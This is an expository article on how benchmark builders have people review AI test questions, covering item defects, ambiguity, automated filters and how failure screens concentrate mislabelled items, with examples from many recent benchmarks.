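# Human review of benchmark questions, and whether passing it shows that failures are the model's own

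## What reviewers check and what the check is meant to prove

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do and to rank them, and some developers use the scores to help decide whether to release a model. Faulty questions make the scores less accurate, so builders commonly have people read the questions before releasing a benchmark and fix or discard the bad ones. Many builders then assume that when a model fails one of the remaining questions, the fault is the model's. Whether that assumption is justified depends on what the reviewers looked for and how much they missed.

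### The parts of an item and the order of work

An item is one benchmark question with everything needed to pose and score it. In a multiple-choice item, the stem is the question text, the key is the answer that counts as correct, and the distractors are the wrong options. Many items also include evidence from which the answer should follow, such as a passage, a video or a set of spreadsheets. The grader marks the response. For multiple choice, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare letters. Longer answers need judgement. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks, used a language model to grade each response against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, about 14 per task.

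A defect is a fault in any part of a benchmark item that can cause a right response to be marked wrong, or a wrong one right. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, checks the problem statement, the final answer and the accompanying rationale separately, since a well-posed question can still have an incorrect answer key.

Benchmark builders usually generate or collect questions, run automated filters over them, have people review what is left, release the result and score models on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) published counts for each stage in *VNU-Bench*, a benchmark whose questions require a model to compare several outlets' news videos of the same event. The team wrote 150 questions by hand, at about 45 minutes each, turned what they had learned into detailed instructions, and had GPT-5 draft more. Of 6,374 drafts, automated filters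 built on three other models removed 2,240: 828 that a model could answer from a single video, 637 in which a second option might also pass as correct, and 775 that every model answered correctly and confidently. In the human audit that followed, reviewers watched all the videos in a group and rated each question on correctness, naturalness and fit to the task. A single "fail" was enough to discard a question. Of the 4,134 questions that reached the reviewers, 2,501 survived, so they discarded about two in five, even though the filters had already screened for ambiguity.

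Other teams have people check only a sample. *VIRA-Bench* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of questions about clips of online tutoring. After filtering, 1,326 items were left, and three experts reviewed 360 of them, accepting 340, revising 16 and removing 4. The other 966 went into the benchmark without that expert audit.

Even where reviewers see everything, outcomes vary widely. For *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark on videos that present data, two reviewers checked each item; 80.1% passed unchanged, 15.4% passed after revision and 4.5% failed. For *Self in Space* (2026), which tests models on drone video, two experts approved 31.5% of 6,174 items unchanged, modified 47.2% and rejected 21.3%. A low rejection rate could come from good drafts or from lenient reviewers, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

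### The four checks

Teams word their criteria differently, but most criteria fall under four checks: natural wording, one right answer, fair distractors and sufficient evidence.

In the wording check, reviewers judge whether a competent speaker would phrase the question that way and understand it on first reading. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, has human reviewers confirm that "the question reads naturally and its meaning is clear". Translated items fail this check in ways that are easy to miss from the source language. In *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to write all letters in upper case, which is meaningless in Korean because the script has no upper case.

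An item has one right answer if the same single option is correct on every reasonable reading of the stem. A stem can be clumsily worded, or have two readings that lead to the same option, and still meet this standard. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) calls a question ambiguous if its readings lead to different answers, and underspecified if it leaves out information needed to settle the answer. Its example of an ambiguous question asks for the covariance of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5). Statisticians divide by the number of pairs if they treat the data as a whole population, which gives 1.25, or by one less if they treat the data as a sample, which gives about 1.67.

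A distractor is fair if it tempts a test-taker who lacks the skill but is plainly wrong to anyone who checks. *EgoMonth* (2026), a benchmark built on a month of first-person video, calls this "challenging but fair". *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) adds that a distractor should be the same type as the answer, so a question whose answer is a city offers other cities.

A distractor, an option meant to be wrong, can lower scores if it is also correct, because a model that picks it is marked wrong. An implausible distractor can raise scores by letting a model find the intended answer by elimination. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that human labelers found implausible distractors in 31 of 271 test items and more than one correct answer in 12. Only those 12 items could help explain why a capable test-taker answered wrongly.

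In the evidence check, reviewers confirm that the answer key follows from the supplied material, without outside facts or a lucky assumption. *KLEAR*'s reviewers use nearly the same wording. For video, timing also matters. *APM-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that watch a wearer's camera feed, and its reviewers confirmed that each question could be answered when it came up, without later footage.

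### A faulty item

Suppose a benchmark contains this passage: "A clinic enrolled 40 patients in March. Twelve left before May. Ten more joined in June." The question is "How many patients were in the trial in the summer?", the options are 28, 38, 40 and 50, and the answer marked correct is 38. The question's writer got 38 by calculating 40 − 12 + 10.

The stem is in ordinary English and passes the wording check, but it fails the other three. "In the trial" can mean taking part at the time, which gives 38, or ever enrolled, which gives 40 + 10 = 50, so two options are defensible. This makes 50 an unfair distractor, because a careful reader has no reason to rule it out. The passage also provides too little evidence, because it doesn't cover departures from May onward. If three people dropped out in July, 35 were still taking part by August, and 35 is not among the options.

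A model that answers 50 here loses the mark, but the lost mark doesn't measure its arithmetic. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used practice questions on a method for organising software teams, reports a similar real case. It traced one wrong answer to ambiguity in how the question related two statements in the official guide, and concluded that the error does not indicate "a straightforward model limitation".

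### Two ways an audit errs

Reviewers make a false acceptance when they pass a defective item, such as the clinic item, and a false rejection when they remove a sound one.

*SALUS* (2026) documents apparent false acceptances in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. The researchers manually reviewed a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set and judged 68 to be erroneous. BIRD's own team also carried out a manual review and published an update in November 2025, which changed 21 of those 68 tasks and left the other 47 as they were. The two teams may have disagreed about some of the 47, but if the SALUS researchers are right, more than two thirds of the errors they found survived the BIRD team's review.

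*Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that take in several kinds of input at once, checked all 2,000 items of its benchmark by hand and flagged 198 on the first pass. A second look found that 133 of those items were fine and had been flagged by a rater who was systematically too strict. Deleting every item flagged on the first pass would have removed these 133 sound items along with the other 65.

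A false acceptance leaves an item in the benchmark on which a good response can be marked wrong. False rejections don't affect the remaining items, but they can change what the benchmark measures if reviewers reject some kinds of item far more often than others. In *Self in Space*, reviewers rejected 41.2% of the path-planning items, about twice the overall rate. Even if all those rejections were correct, the released test has less path planning than its designers intended.

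### What the audit is meant to prove

The argument that many builders rely on, often without spelling it out, has three steps:

1. The items passed human review.
2. So the items are sound.
3. So a wrong answer shows a model limit.

A model limit is a lack of ability or reliability in the system tested, not a fault in the item, the grader or the test set-up. Passing review does not guarantee that an item is sound if reviewers accepted any faulty items or checked only a sample. Even when every item is sound, a failure may not be a model limit, for instance if the grader misread a correct response. It is equally a mistake to treat a model's failure as a sign that the item is bad, as *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* states explicitly.

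Benchmark builders do want review to show that failures are the model's own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 account of an audit of a coding benchmark, says the goal is to ensure that "task failures reflect genuine model limitations" and that successes reflect complete and valid solutions. Benchek and colleagues checked that the supplied files were enough to solve each accounting task and that an expert could defend only one answer, "so that rubric grades measure model ability rather than dataset defects". Those are two of the four checks. The check on distractors does not apply, because the tasks are not multiple choice.

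Kim and colleagues come closer to the full set. For some of their multiple-choice questions about Korean recordings, a language model wrote the drafts, and human annotators checked that each was natural and answerable and removed those that had ambiguous distractors or required outside knowledge. Their remark about attribution concerns a different stage. Before translating existing English benchmarks, they used two language models to find wrong answer keys, corrected 221 errors, and explained that leaving them in would "make target-language model errors difficult to interpret". This claim is more modest than the three-step argument, because it doesn't imply that errors become easy to interpret once the keys are right.

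In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) conclude that weaknesses in computation and in selecting evidence contribute most to the models' reasoning failures. An expert reviewed every item in their 400-question evaluation set on company accounts and share prices, but their conclusion doesn't rest on that review alone. In one condition, they gave the models only the financial indicators that experts had marked as relevant, which helps to separate trouble finding the evidence from trouble reasoning about it.

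### One wrong answer and a whole score

The same audit can be good enough to support one kind of claim about a model and useless for another. One kind is about a single item, such as "this model got this item wrong because it cannot do the task." The other is about a whole benchmark, such as "this model's score shows that it falls well short of experts."

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of them defective. A model answers 90% of the sound items correctly and matches the key on 20% of the defective ones. It fails 95 sound items and 40 defective ones, so defects account for 30% of its failures although they make up only 5% of the benchmark. Now let a better model answer 98% of the sound items. It fails 19 of those and the same 40 defective ones, and about two thirds of its failures come from defects. In general, with a defect rate $\rho$, accuracy $a$ on sound items and a rate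 $b$ of matching the key on defective ones, the share of failures that fall on defective items is

$$\frac{\rho(1-b)}{\rho(1-b)+(1-\rho)(1-a)}$$

and it climbs towards 1 as $a$ does. An audit that leaves 95% of items sound therefore says less and less about any single failure as models improve.

Claims about overall scores can tolerate more defective items than claims about individual failures. On the tutoring benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the best model scored 61.3%, while a majority vote of three experts matched the key on 91.0% of a 200-item subset. Even if every disagreement between the experts and the key marks a defective item, defects could explain at most 9 points of the model's 38.7-point shortfall, assuming the subset is typical of the rest. This is not a strict bound, because experts can share a mistake with the key, but defects would have to be far more common than the experts'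 results suggest to explain the whole shortfall. The same evidence can't be used to tell which of the wrong answers were the model's own errors.

Flawed questions affect rankings more easily than large gaps between models, because neighbouring models' scores often differ by less than the defect rate. Stanford AI Lab reported 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared. *HLE-Verified* reports that verifying and revising Humanity's Last Exam raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose problem or answer had been wrong.

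## What automated filters leave for people to find

Automated filters, both rules and models, often discard most of a benchmark's draft questions before anyone looks at them. Each filter tests for particular faults and leaves the others in place. Filters that select for difficulty can also raise the share of defective questions among those that remain.

### A worked pipeline

*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 questions for search agents, which are language models that can search the web and open pages. People who write such questions tend to choose well-known subjects, which are easy to look up. The team instead started from a graph of about 7.6 million Wikipedia articles and the links between them. In the simpler of its two designs, a program picks an obscure article as the answer and three articles that the answer links to. The answer must be the only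 article of its type that links to all three, but for each pair of the three, at least one other article of that type must link to both. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then describes the links without naming the articles and turns the descriptions into a question.

Each draft question goes through four automated filters:

1. A coverage check compares the question with the original links and looks for anything omitted, added or distorted.
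2. An answer check has a search agent confirm that the key meets every condition in the question.
3. A search for alternative answers has several agents of different strength attempt the question independently. If any of their answers also meets every condition, the question goes.
4. A difficulty filter has a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent attempt the question several times. The team drops questions that the agent answers correctly across multiple trials.

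Professional annotators reviewed the remaining questions. They passed 75.5% unchanged, passed 22.3% after small changes such as fixing unnatural phrasing, and discarded 2.2%. None of the four filters tests for natural wording, so it makes sense that most of the corrections were to wording.

Confirming that each question had only one answer was harder. The annotators confirmed this for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, or about 159 questions, they searched thoroughly and found no other answer, but could not rule one out. The graph guarantees a unique answer only according to Wikipedia's links, which can omit facts about the world that also fit the question. For example, a musician may have worked with a producer even if the musician's article doesn't link to the producer's.

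A failed search for alternative answers is also weaker evidence that none exist when the questions are harder. The best model that Zhao and colleagues tested found the intended answer on only 34.7% of the questions, and agents that rarely find it are unlikely to find a second answer that fits equally well. The difficulty filter then removes the easier questions, where a failed search is the strongest evidence.

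### What the common filters catch and miss

Automated checks of format and structure take little effort and are reliable within their scope. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built multiple-choice questions that require an agent to follow citations from one research paper to another. A program checked that every paper needed for an answer was in the collection, could be reached through citations and had some text, and it removed 71 of 1,149 items. Human reviewers later found 12 items for which the extracted text was empty, mangled or incomplete. The program had missed these because it tested whether a paper had sections, but not whether they were usable. A simple length filter then removed 27 more items that the reviewers had missed, in which a parsing error had produced a single section of more than 70,015 characters, typically by merging a paper's main text with its appendix.

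Format checks don't test whether the answer key is right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged suspect items statistically and then inspected them by hand. In some, the key marked one response as better because it met a surface requirement, such as a format, though the rejected response better served the purpose of the prompt. Others had inherited mistakes from older benchmarks, including GSM8K, whose keys later builders had treated as settled.

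Many teams ask a language model to judge each item's content. *DKL* (2026) had a model rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and dropped everything below a 10. Even this cut-off removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed.

*RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document retrieval, reports how often its model judge rejected sound items and accepted faulty ones. Researchers reviewed 480 items from two filtering stages, 240 that the judge had rejected and 240 that it had accepted. They considered 110 of the rejected items sound and 20 of the accepted items faulty. The paper gives those 20 as 4.2% of all 480 items, but the share is 8.3% among accepted items, the only ones that go into a benchmark. The researchers tolerated so many false rejections because they judged that a flawed question does more harm than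 a lost one. *DatBench* (2026), a filtered collection of tests for models that read images, also accepts losing some valid items among the hardest, which can make a benchmark easier as well as smaller.

A model that detects flaws well in one kind of item may do badly on another. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used to detect writing flaws, scored 0.66 on items from language-model benchmarks and 0.39 on educational ones. The score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of flaws found, and 1 is perfect. When models revised items from the benchmark TruthfulQA to repair flaws, the share with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model, but the automated detector also found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised items.

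Another common filter tests whether a model can answer the question without its evidence. If it can, the options may give the answer away, or the answer may be common knowledge. For *DataVista*, the benchmark on data videos, the team gave Gemini-3-Flash only the questions and options, and removed the 21,804 of 28,897 candidates it answered correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a stronger model, then attempted a sample of the retained questions without the videos and got 55.6% right, compared with about 21% expected from random selection. Passing this filter therefore shows only that one model answered incorrectly once without the video, not that the question requires the video.

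Park and colleagues used three models for a similar test and dropped 68 items that the models could answer from the starting paper alone. They also ran a consensus filter, in which they gave the three models all the papers needed for the answer and dropped 434 items for which the models could not converge on the key. A consensus filter helps remove items with wrong keys or with distractors that are also correct, but it also removes sound items that are too hard for the models.

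### Why a failure screen concentrates defects

A failure screen keeps only the questions that chosen models get wrong. Benchmark builders use one when models have become so good at ordinary questions that scores no longer separate them. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark with images, started with 68,214 questions and removed every question that any of four models answered correctly, leaving 3,466.

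A filter that removes questions models answer correctly doesn't distinguish questions that are too hard for the models from questions with a wrong answer key. Easy, sound questions drop out quickly, but those with wrong keys tend to stay, because a model is marked correct only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Each additional model removes more sound questions, so defective ones make up a larger share of what is left.

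Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of survivors that are defective, $\pi$ is the share of all items that are defective, $c$ is the share of defective items that survive, and $f$ is the share of all items that survive. Screening raises the defect rate whenever $c$ is larger than $f$.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, 50 of them defective. The screen keeps 45 of the defective items and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so 140 survive. Then $\pi = 0.05$, $c = 0.9$ and $f = 0.14$, which gives $\theta = 0.32$. The defect rate has risen from 5% to 32%, even though the screen removed five defective items and added none.

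*KMMMU* uses its screen only to select for difficulty and relies on source answer keys and human verification for validity. But the order of work matters, and manual verification came before the screening. If, hypothetically, 1% of the 68,214 keys were still wrong when screening began and half of those questions passed the screen, about 340 of the final 3,466 questions, or one in ten, would be defective.

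Filters built for another purpose can also partly select for questions that models fail. In *TOC-Bench*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that require a model to follow objects through a video. They removed items that a model could answer from the text alone, from single frames, or from frames in shuffled order, which cut 45,527 items to 17,900. The shuffling test removed an item if the model answered correctly with both the ordered and the shuffled frames. It kept items that the model answered correctly only with the ordered frames, but it also kept items that the model got wrong both times, as will often happen when the answer key is wrong.

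### How large the effect is

Measuring the concentration directly requires a large set of items whose true defects are known. Guo used the validation set of ImageNet, 50,000 photographs that each carry one label from 1,000 classes. People have relabelled all of them twice. For ReImageNet, which Guo treats as the main reference, annotators drew a box around every object they noticed. Guo counted the original label as wrong if no box matched it, and by that standard 11.1% of the labels are wrong. For the other relabelling, ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, and the figure is 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.

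Guo then used 103 public image classifiers to build hundreds of screens that keep only the images classifiers get wrong. A screen using one standard classifier keeps about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Only 1,892 images remain when all 66 classifiers in the main group, which were trained on ImageNet's labels, have to fail. Of the 1,833 that ReImageNet's annotators could decide, 61% have wrong labels, or 69% according to ReaL. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what a benchmark builder would hope to find.

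Guo's counts imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived this screen, against 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. The screen removed most of the label errors because at least one classifier had reproduced the wrong label, but it removed an even larger share of the correctly labelled images.

The share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving images halved. A curve fitted to the 66 classifiers predicted the results of screens built from 36 others to within 2.4 percentage points on average, though those screens used the same photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection gathered in the same way, the curve predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers missed, but a human relabelling found 67%. Builders can therefore expect the effect on new material, but the curve is not a reliable guide to its size.

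Published benchmarks show the effect too. The ImageNet-Hard team kept images that one model misclassified in all 324 cropped versions, removed 2,280 with debatable labels, and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy. Half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those images have no correct label among the accepted answers. When both methods select the same number of items, strict screens find wrong labels about as well as ranking items by the classifiers' confidence in their labels, so builders can also use model failures to choose which items to review.

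### Two benchmarks without the expected concentration

ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that classifiers got wrong. One annotator, who saw no model output, checked 200 of them for Guo and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 whose labels the annotator could judge. That rate is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole, but the rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images have wrong labels.

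Part of the explanation is that ImageNet-A's screen let the classifiers choose among only 200 classes. That restriction reduces the number of surviving images but hardly raises the share with wrong labels. When Guo applied the rule to ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, 24.1% of the survivors had wrong labels, far below the predicted 60.4%. That is still well above the 6.5% in the pool, so the restriction can't be the full explanation. After the screen, ImageNet-A's builders also had people select clear pictures of single objects, which may have removed many of the errors. Guo omitted this step.

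AdVQA is a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models. Guo had no verified answer keys for it, so Guo measured disagreement instead, counting a question as disputed if no answer came from more than four of ten annotators. Guo expected more disputed questions than in VQA v2, an ordinary set of the same type, but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). AdVQA's builders had shown each question to two more annotators, and to a third if those two disagreed, and kept it only if at least two judged it answerable from the image. Guo suggested this review as the reason only after seeing the result, and the two sets also use different images, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

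In both cases people checked the items after the screen. Guo used the same order on ImageNet, starting with the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and keeping the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled class and no other. Classifiers not used in the screening averaged 22% accuracy on the screened images, 44% on the confirmed ones and 79% on the full validation set. The confirmed images were still hard, but bad labels had caused much of the apparent difficulty.

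### What reviewers found after filtering

For *AgentHop*, seven graduate students from the research team reviewed 1,078 items and flagged 116. The lead author reviewed these and retired 35. Of those, 12 had broken text, six did not need all the papers they cited, six were trivial or of low quality, and six had answers that did not address the question. The other five had assorted faults, and only one had a second defensible option. The consensus filter may already have removed most items with that fault.

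*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-ended questions about videos. Two model judges scored every item, and people settled the cases where the judges disagreed. Annotators then checked a random sample of 1,000 items, including some that no person had looked at before, against the original videos. They removed 44, some because the video contradicted the answer. Agreement between the two models evidently did not guarantee that an item was sound.

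| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Passed unchanged | Revised, or kept with a flag | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHop, Park and colleagues | 1,078 | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| *DataVista* | 7,093 | 80.1% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| TOC-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 3,000 | not given | not given | 22.6% |
| EG-VQA, Huang and colleagues | 1,000 | 93.2% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

The last column does not rank the benchmarks by quality, because the reviewers started from very different pools. People wrote DataVista's questions while watching the videos, whereas TOC-Bench's came from software that tracks objects and sometimes loses them. Chen and colleagues also kept as many items as possible from the rarer question types, so their 3,000 are not a typical sample of the 17,900 that passed the filters.

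The rules for removal differed as well. TOC-Bench's annotators repaired minor faults and removed an item only for a severe one, such as a wrong answer or a tracking error, so minor wording problems don't explain its high removal rate. They kept 2,323 of the 3,000 items. At AgentHop, a reviewer's objection led only to a second look, and 81 of the 116 flagged items stayed in.

Reviewers also had different chances of noticing a fault. Each AgentHop item had one reviewer, who was told to spend no more than three minutes on it and typically took 88 seconds. The reviewer also saw a guide written by GPT-5.4, the model that had written the question. DataVista used pairs of reviewers who had not helped write the questions. If reviewers rejected no sound items, a removal rate of 4.5% could mean that 5% of the items were defective and reviewers caught nine in ten of them, or that 15% were defective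 and reviewers caught three in ten.

The EG-VQA audit removed 44 invalid items from the 1,000 that people checked. The benchmark's other 10,838 items were not in the sample. If they are invalid at the same rate, 4.4%, about 480 invalid items are still in the benchmark.

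## Checking the wording and whether only one answer is right

Reviewers can judge a question's wording without working out its answer, so it makes sense to check the wording first. Confirming that only one answer is right takes longer, and a well-worded question can easily have two right answers.

### When odd wording matters

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPAMBIGQA*, had a program assemble search steps over Wikipedia data and a language model turn the steps into 3,600 questions. Questions written this way can sound stilted, so three annotators rated a sample for fluency on a 3-point scale. The guidelines give an example for each grade:

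- Grade 3 is fluent and free of errors: "Which directors have worked with Saoirse Ronan on two or more films?"
- Grade 2 is understandable despite a few grammatical errors, such as "after collaborated with Steven Spielberg".
- Grade 1 does not resemble natural language: "Saoirse Ronan on two or more films who directors worked?"

The guidelines also tell annotators not to deduct marks for spelling, punctuation or tense unless the error significantly affects the fluency or the aim of the question. This partly conflicts with grade 2, which the scale defines by grammatical errors, but it is right for a benchmark, because an error that leaves the question's meaning intact can't cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

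The average naturalness rating was 2.86 for 90 ordinary questions and 2.91 for 90 questions that contained a deliberately ambiguous name. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 for the ordinary questions and 0.63 for the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous questions sounded just as natural as the others, so a naturalness rating can't replace a check for a second answer.

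Kim and colleagues checked answerability and wording separately when they audited 360 items from their three Korean speech benchmarks. Two bilingual annotators independently judged, yes or no, whether each item had enough evidence to determine the intended answer without ambiguity, and rated the naturalness of the translated items on a 4-point scale. Both annotators judged 91.2% of the items answerable and 84.6% of the translated ones natural. In KVoiceBench, the largest of the three benchmarks, 29 items failed on naturalness and 14 on answerability, so at least 15 awkwardly worded items still had a clear answer.

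Annotators attributed low naturalness ratings to translated phrasing for 23 items, the quality of the synthetic voice for 20, and the conversion of written symbols into speech for 15. These reasons differ in importance because a conversion error can change the question itself. For example, a slash means "per" in a unit such as g/mL, but elsewhere it may only mark a pause.

Wording can also give away the answer. Reviewers for *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on spatial understanding of streaming video, look for words that the question shares with only one option. If a question asks where the cyclist turned and only one option mentions a cycle lane, a model may choose it without watching the video. If odd wording doesn't change the question or hint at the answer, reviewers can correct it and keep the item.

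### A procedure for finding a second answer

Checking the key is fairly direct. Ruling out every other option, which *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) also requires of a multiple-choice item, takes a search. Several teams' protocols contain parts of the following procedure:

1. Answer the question without seeing the key.
2. List every reading of the stem that a competent reader might adopt.
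3. Write down the assumptions that each reading needs to produce an answer.
4. Search for a second valid answer under any of those readings.
5. Only then compare the results with the key.

Reviewers don't see the answer key at first because a reviewer who has seen it may just confirm that it works. In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of sign language translation benchmarks, the human judge answers from the reference text before seeing the key, so agreement with the key is "measured without anchoring". *OVO-S-Bench* similarly hides the first annotator's notes from the second.

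Listing a question's possible readings has to be an explicit step, because people rarely do it unprompted. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collected 173 questions about company accounts, each with two answers that official filings support. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. Five annotators saw the questions and source passages and recorded the answer they would treat as correct. They were unanimous on 93% of the questions and reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. An audit that relied on agreement among annotators would have passed nearly all of these questions.

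The choice of reading can change scores a lot. The researchers took one set of answers from GPT-4o, which could search the filings, and graded them against two answer keys. The model scored 37.0% when the key followed the reading a non-expert would assume, and 12.1% when it followed the other reading.

People are much better at recognising readings than at thinking of them. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers who were shown ambiguous sentences with candidate interpretations marked the true ones as plausible 96.7% of the time. They also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were close but often inexact paraphrases, so their approval alone doesn't prove that a reading is sound. For most examples, two linguistics students listed the readings independently, and a third person merged the lists and could add readings that both had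 missed. Benchmark reviewers could divide the work in the same way. They should also keep looking after they find a second reading, since the ambiguous general-knowledge questions that *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) takes from AmbigQA have 3.2 readings on average.

No question states every assumption, so reviewers need a rule for which omissions count as faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) treats a missing assumption as a benchmark error if the intended answer depends on it and the reader can't infer it unambiguously from the problem. By that rule, a problem about a dropped ball need not say that the ball is on Earth. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) found a clear fault in SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, where one question refers to including air resistance in "the previous problem" but the benchmark doesn't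 supply that earlier problem.

*ReSTI* (2026), an audit of the video benchmark STI-Bench, writes a "measurement contract" for each question to make its assumptions explicit. The contract breaks the question into the details that determine its answer, and the auditors look in the source data for any that are missing. They accepted 1,782 of 2,064 questions, some only after correcting the question or rewriting its contract.

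If the reviewer found one answer and it matches the key, the item passes this check. If the reviewer's only answer differs from the key, one of them is wrong and someone has to work out which. If two answers are defensible because the stem can be read two ways, the stem needs rewording. If both are right on the same reading, an open-ended question needs a longer list of accepted answers, while in a multiple-choice item the second answer may be one of the distractors. Kim and colleagues found that incomplete lists of accepted answers were one of the most common faults in the English benchmarks they translated. For example, a key might accept only one language for a country that has several.

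The clinic question from earlier, "How many patients were in the trial in the summer?", has more readings than the two that gave 38 (the key) and 50 (the distractor). "In the summer" can mean one moment in the season or all of it, and for a clinic in Sydney the summer starts in December. The key also needs more assumptions than the distractor, because both assume that nobody else joined, but only 38 assumes that nobody left from May onward.

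A better stem is "How many patients were still in the trial at the end of August?" The word "still" rules out counting people who had left, and the date replaces the season. The stem now has one reading, but the item is not yet sound because the gap in the passage remains.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Reviewers can find readings more systematically if they have a list of common kinds of ambiguity to work through:

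- Reference: a name can fit several things. One question from Ji and colleagues asks which actors in the film *The Island* have had an Academy Award nomination, but several films have that title.
- Time: in an example from Liu, Wu and colleagues, a couple says in March that they will marry "next December", which could be nine months away or 21.
- Scope: a statement can apply to more or less than the writer intended. "The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean that many schools allow it or that few have banned it. Meta's operating income is also a matter of scope.
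- Unit: one SciBench problem omits the units of a force constant, and the answer is 27 or 113 kJ/mol depending on which units the reader assumes.
- Unstated convention: a field may have more than one standard method. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found a biology question that asked for a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, which looks for biological pathways that stand out in the data, without choosing between two common ways of doing it.

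Faults like these can account for most of a benchmark's problems. In BIXBench, the biology benchmark that includes the KEGG question, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* traced 21 of 24 issues to missing requirements or ambiguous definitions in the instructions. Specialist benchmarks may need further categories, such as the version of a filing, which *FinInteract* lists because companies sometimes amend or restate their accounts.

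A question checked for one kind of ambiguity can still be ambiguous in another way. Ji and colleagues deliberately varied names, and acknowledge that they don't cover every other kind of ambiguity. One of their non-ambiguous questions is which actors have appeared in at least three Quentin Tarantino feature films. GPT-5 gave two lists, with Uma Thurman only on the longer one, because it was unclear whether the two volumes of *Kill Bill* count as one film and whether uncredited voice roles count.

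### Telling ambiguity from difficulty

An expert who hesitates over a question may not know the answer, or may see that it has two. A rule based only on the answers can't distinguish these cases. *UrduMMLU* (2026) collected exam questions without answer keys and had two annotators answer each one. It kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither flagged the question or marked themselves unsure. This removed 1,611 questions for disagreement, 1,247 for flags and 243 for uncertainty. Like a consensus filter built on models, the rule can also remove sound questions that are merely hard, and some of the 1,611 may have been such questions.

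A more informative test is to reword the question so that it has only one reading, then ask it again. Liu, Wu and colleagues did this with pairs of sentences, asking nine workers whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple", four workers saw a contradiction and five did not. When the first sentence specified that the two were married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the wording allowed only one reading. The workers had disagreed mostly because they read the sentences differently, not because the judgements were hard.

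Models show a similar pattern on *FinInteract*. GPT-5 gave the intended answer to 20.2% of the questions when it could ask a simulated user for clarification, and to 95.4% when the researchers supplied the intended reading. The difficulty was evidently in finding the intended reading, not in the accounting. People also struggled to find it by asking, and scored only 30% on a sample of 50 questions.

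If reviewers still disagree after the item's interpretation is fixed, the item may simply be hard, or the reviewers may not know the subject well enough. Vague review instructions can also cause disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out that annotators may understand an item in the same way but apply vague labelling rules differently, which clearer instructions can fix. Collecting reasons as well as answers helps show why reviewers disagree. For example, "It depends on whether you count people who left" suggests that the item is ambiguous, while "I can't get past the second integral" suggests that it is difficult.

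### What a vote on clarity can miss

Some teams have annotators vote on whether a question is clear. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions with several correct options, all of which the model must select. Five annotators rated how far they agreed that each question's text and options were "clearly written", and the team kept a question only if a share above 0.8 agreed or strongly agreed. Four out of five is exactly 0.8, so the rule, read literally, requires all five to agree.

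Even this strict rule let faulty questions through. More experienced annotators then worked out the answers to the 1,650 remaining questions, and the team discarded 47 for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for poor quality. (The released benchmark has 1,604 questions, so these counts do not quite add up.)

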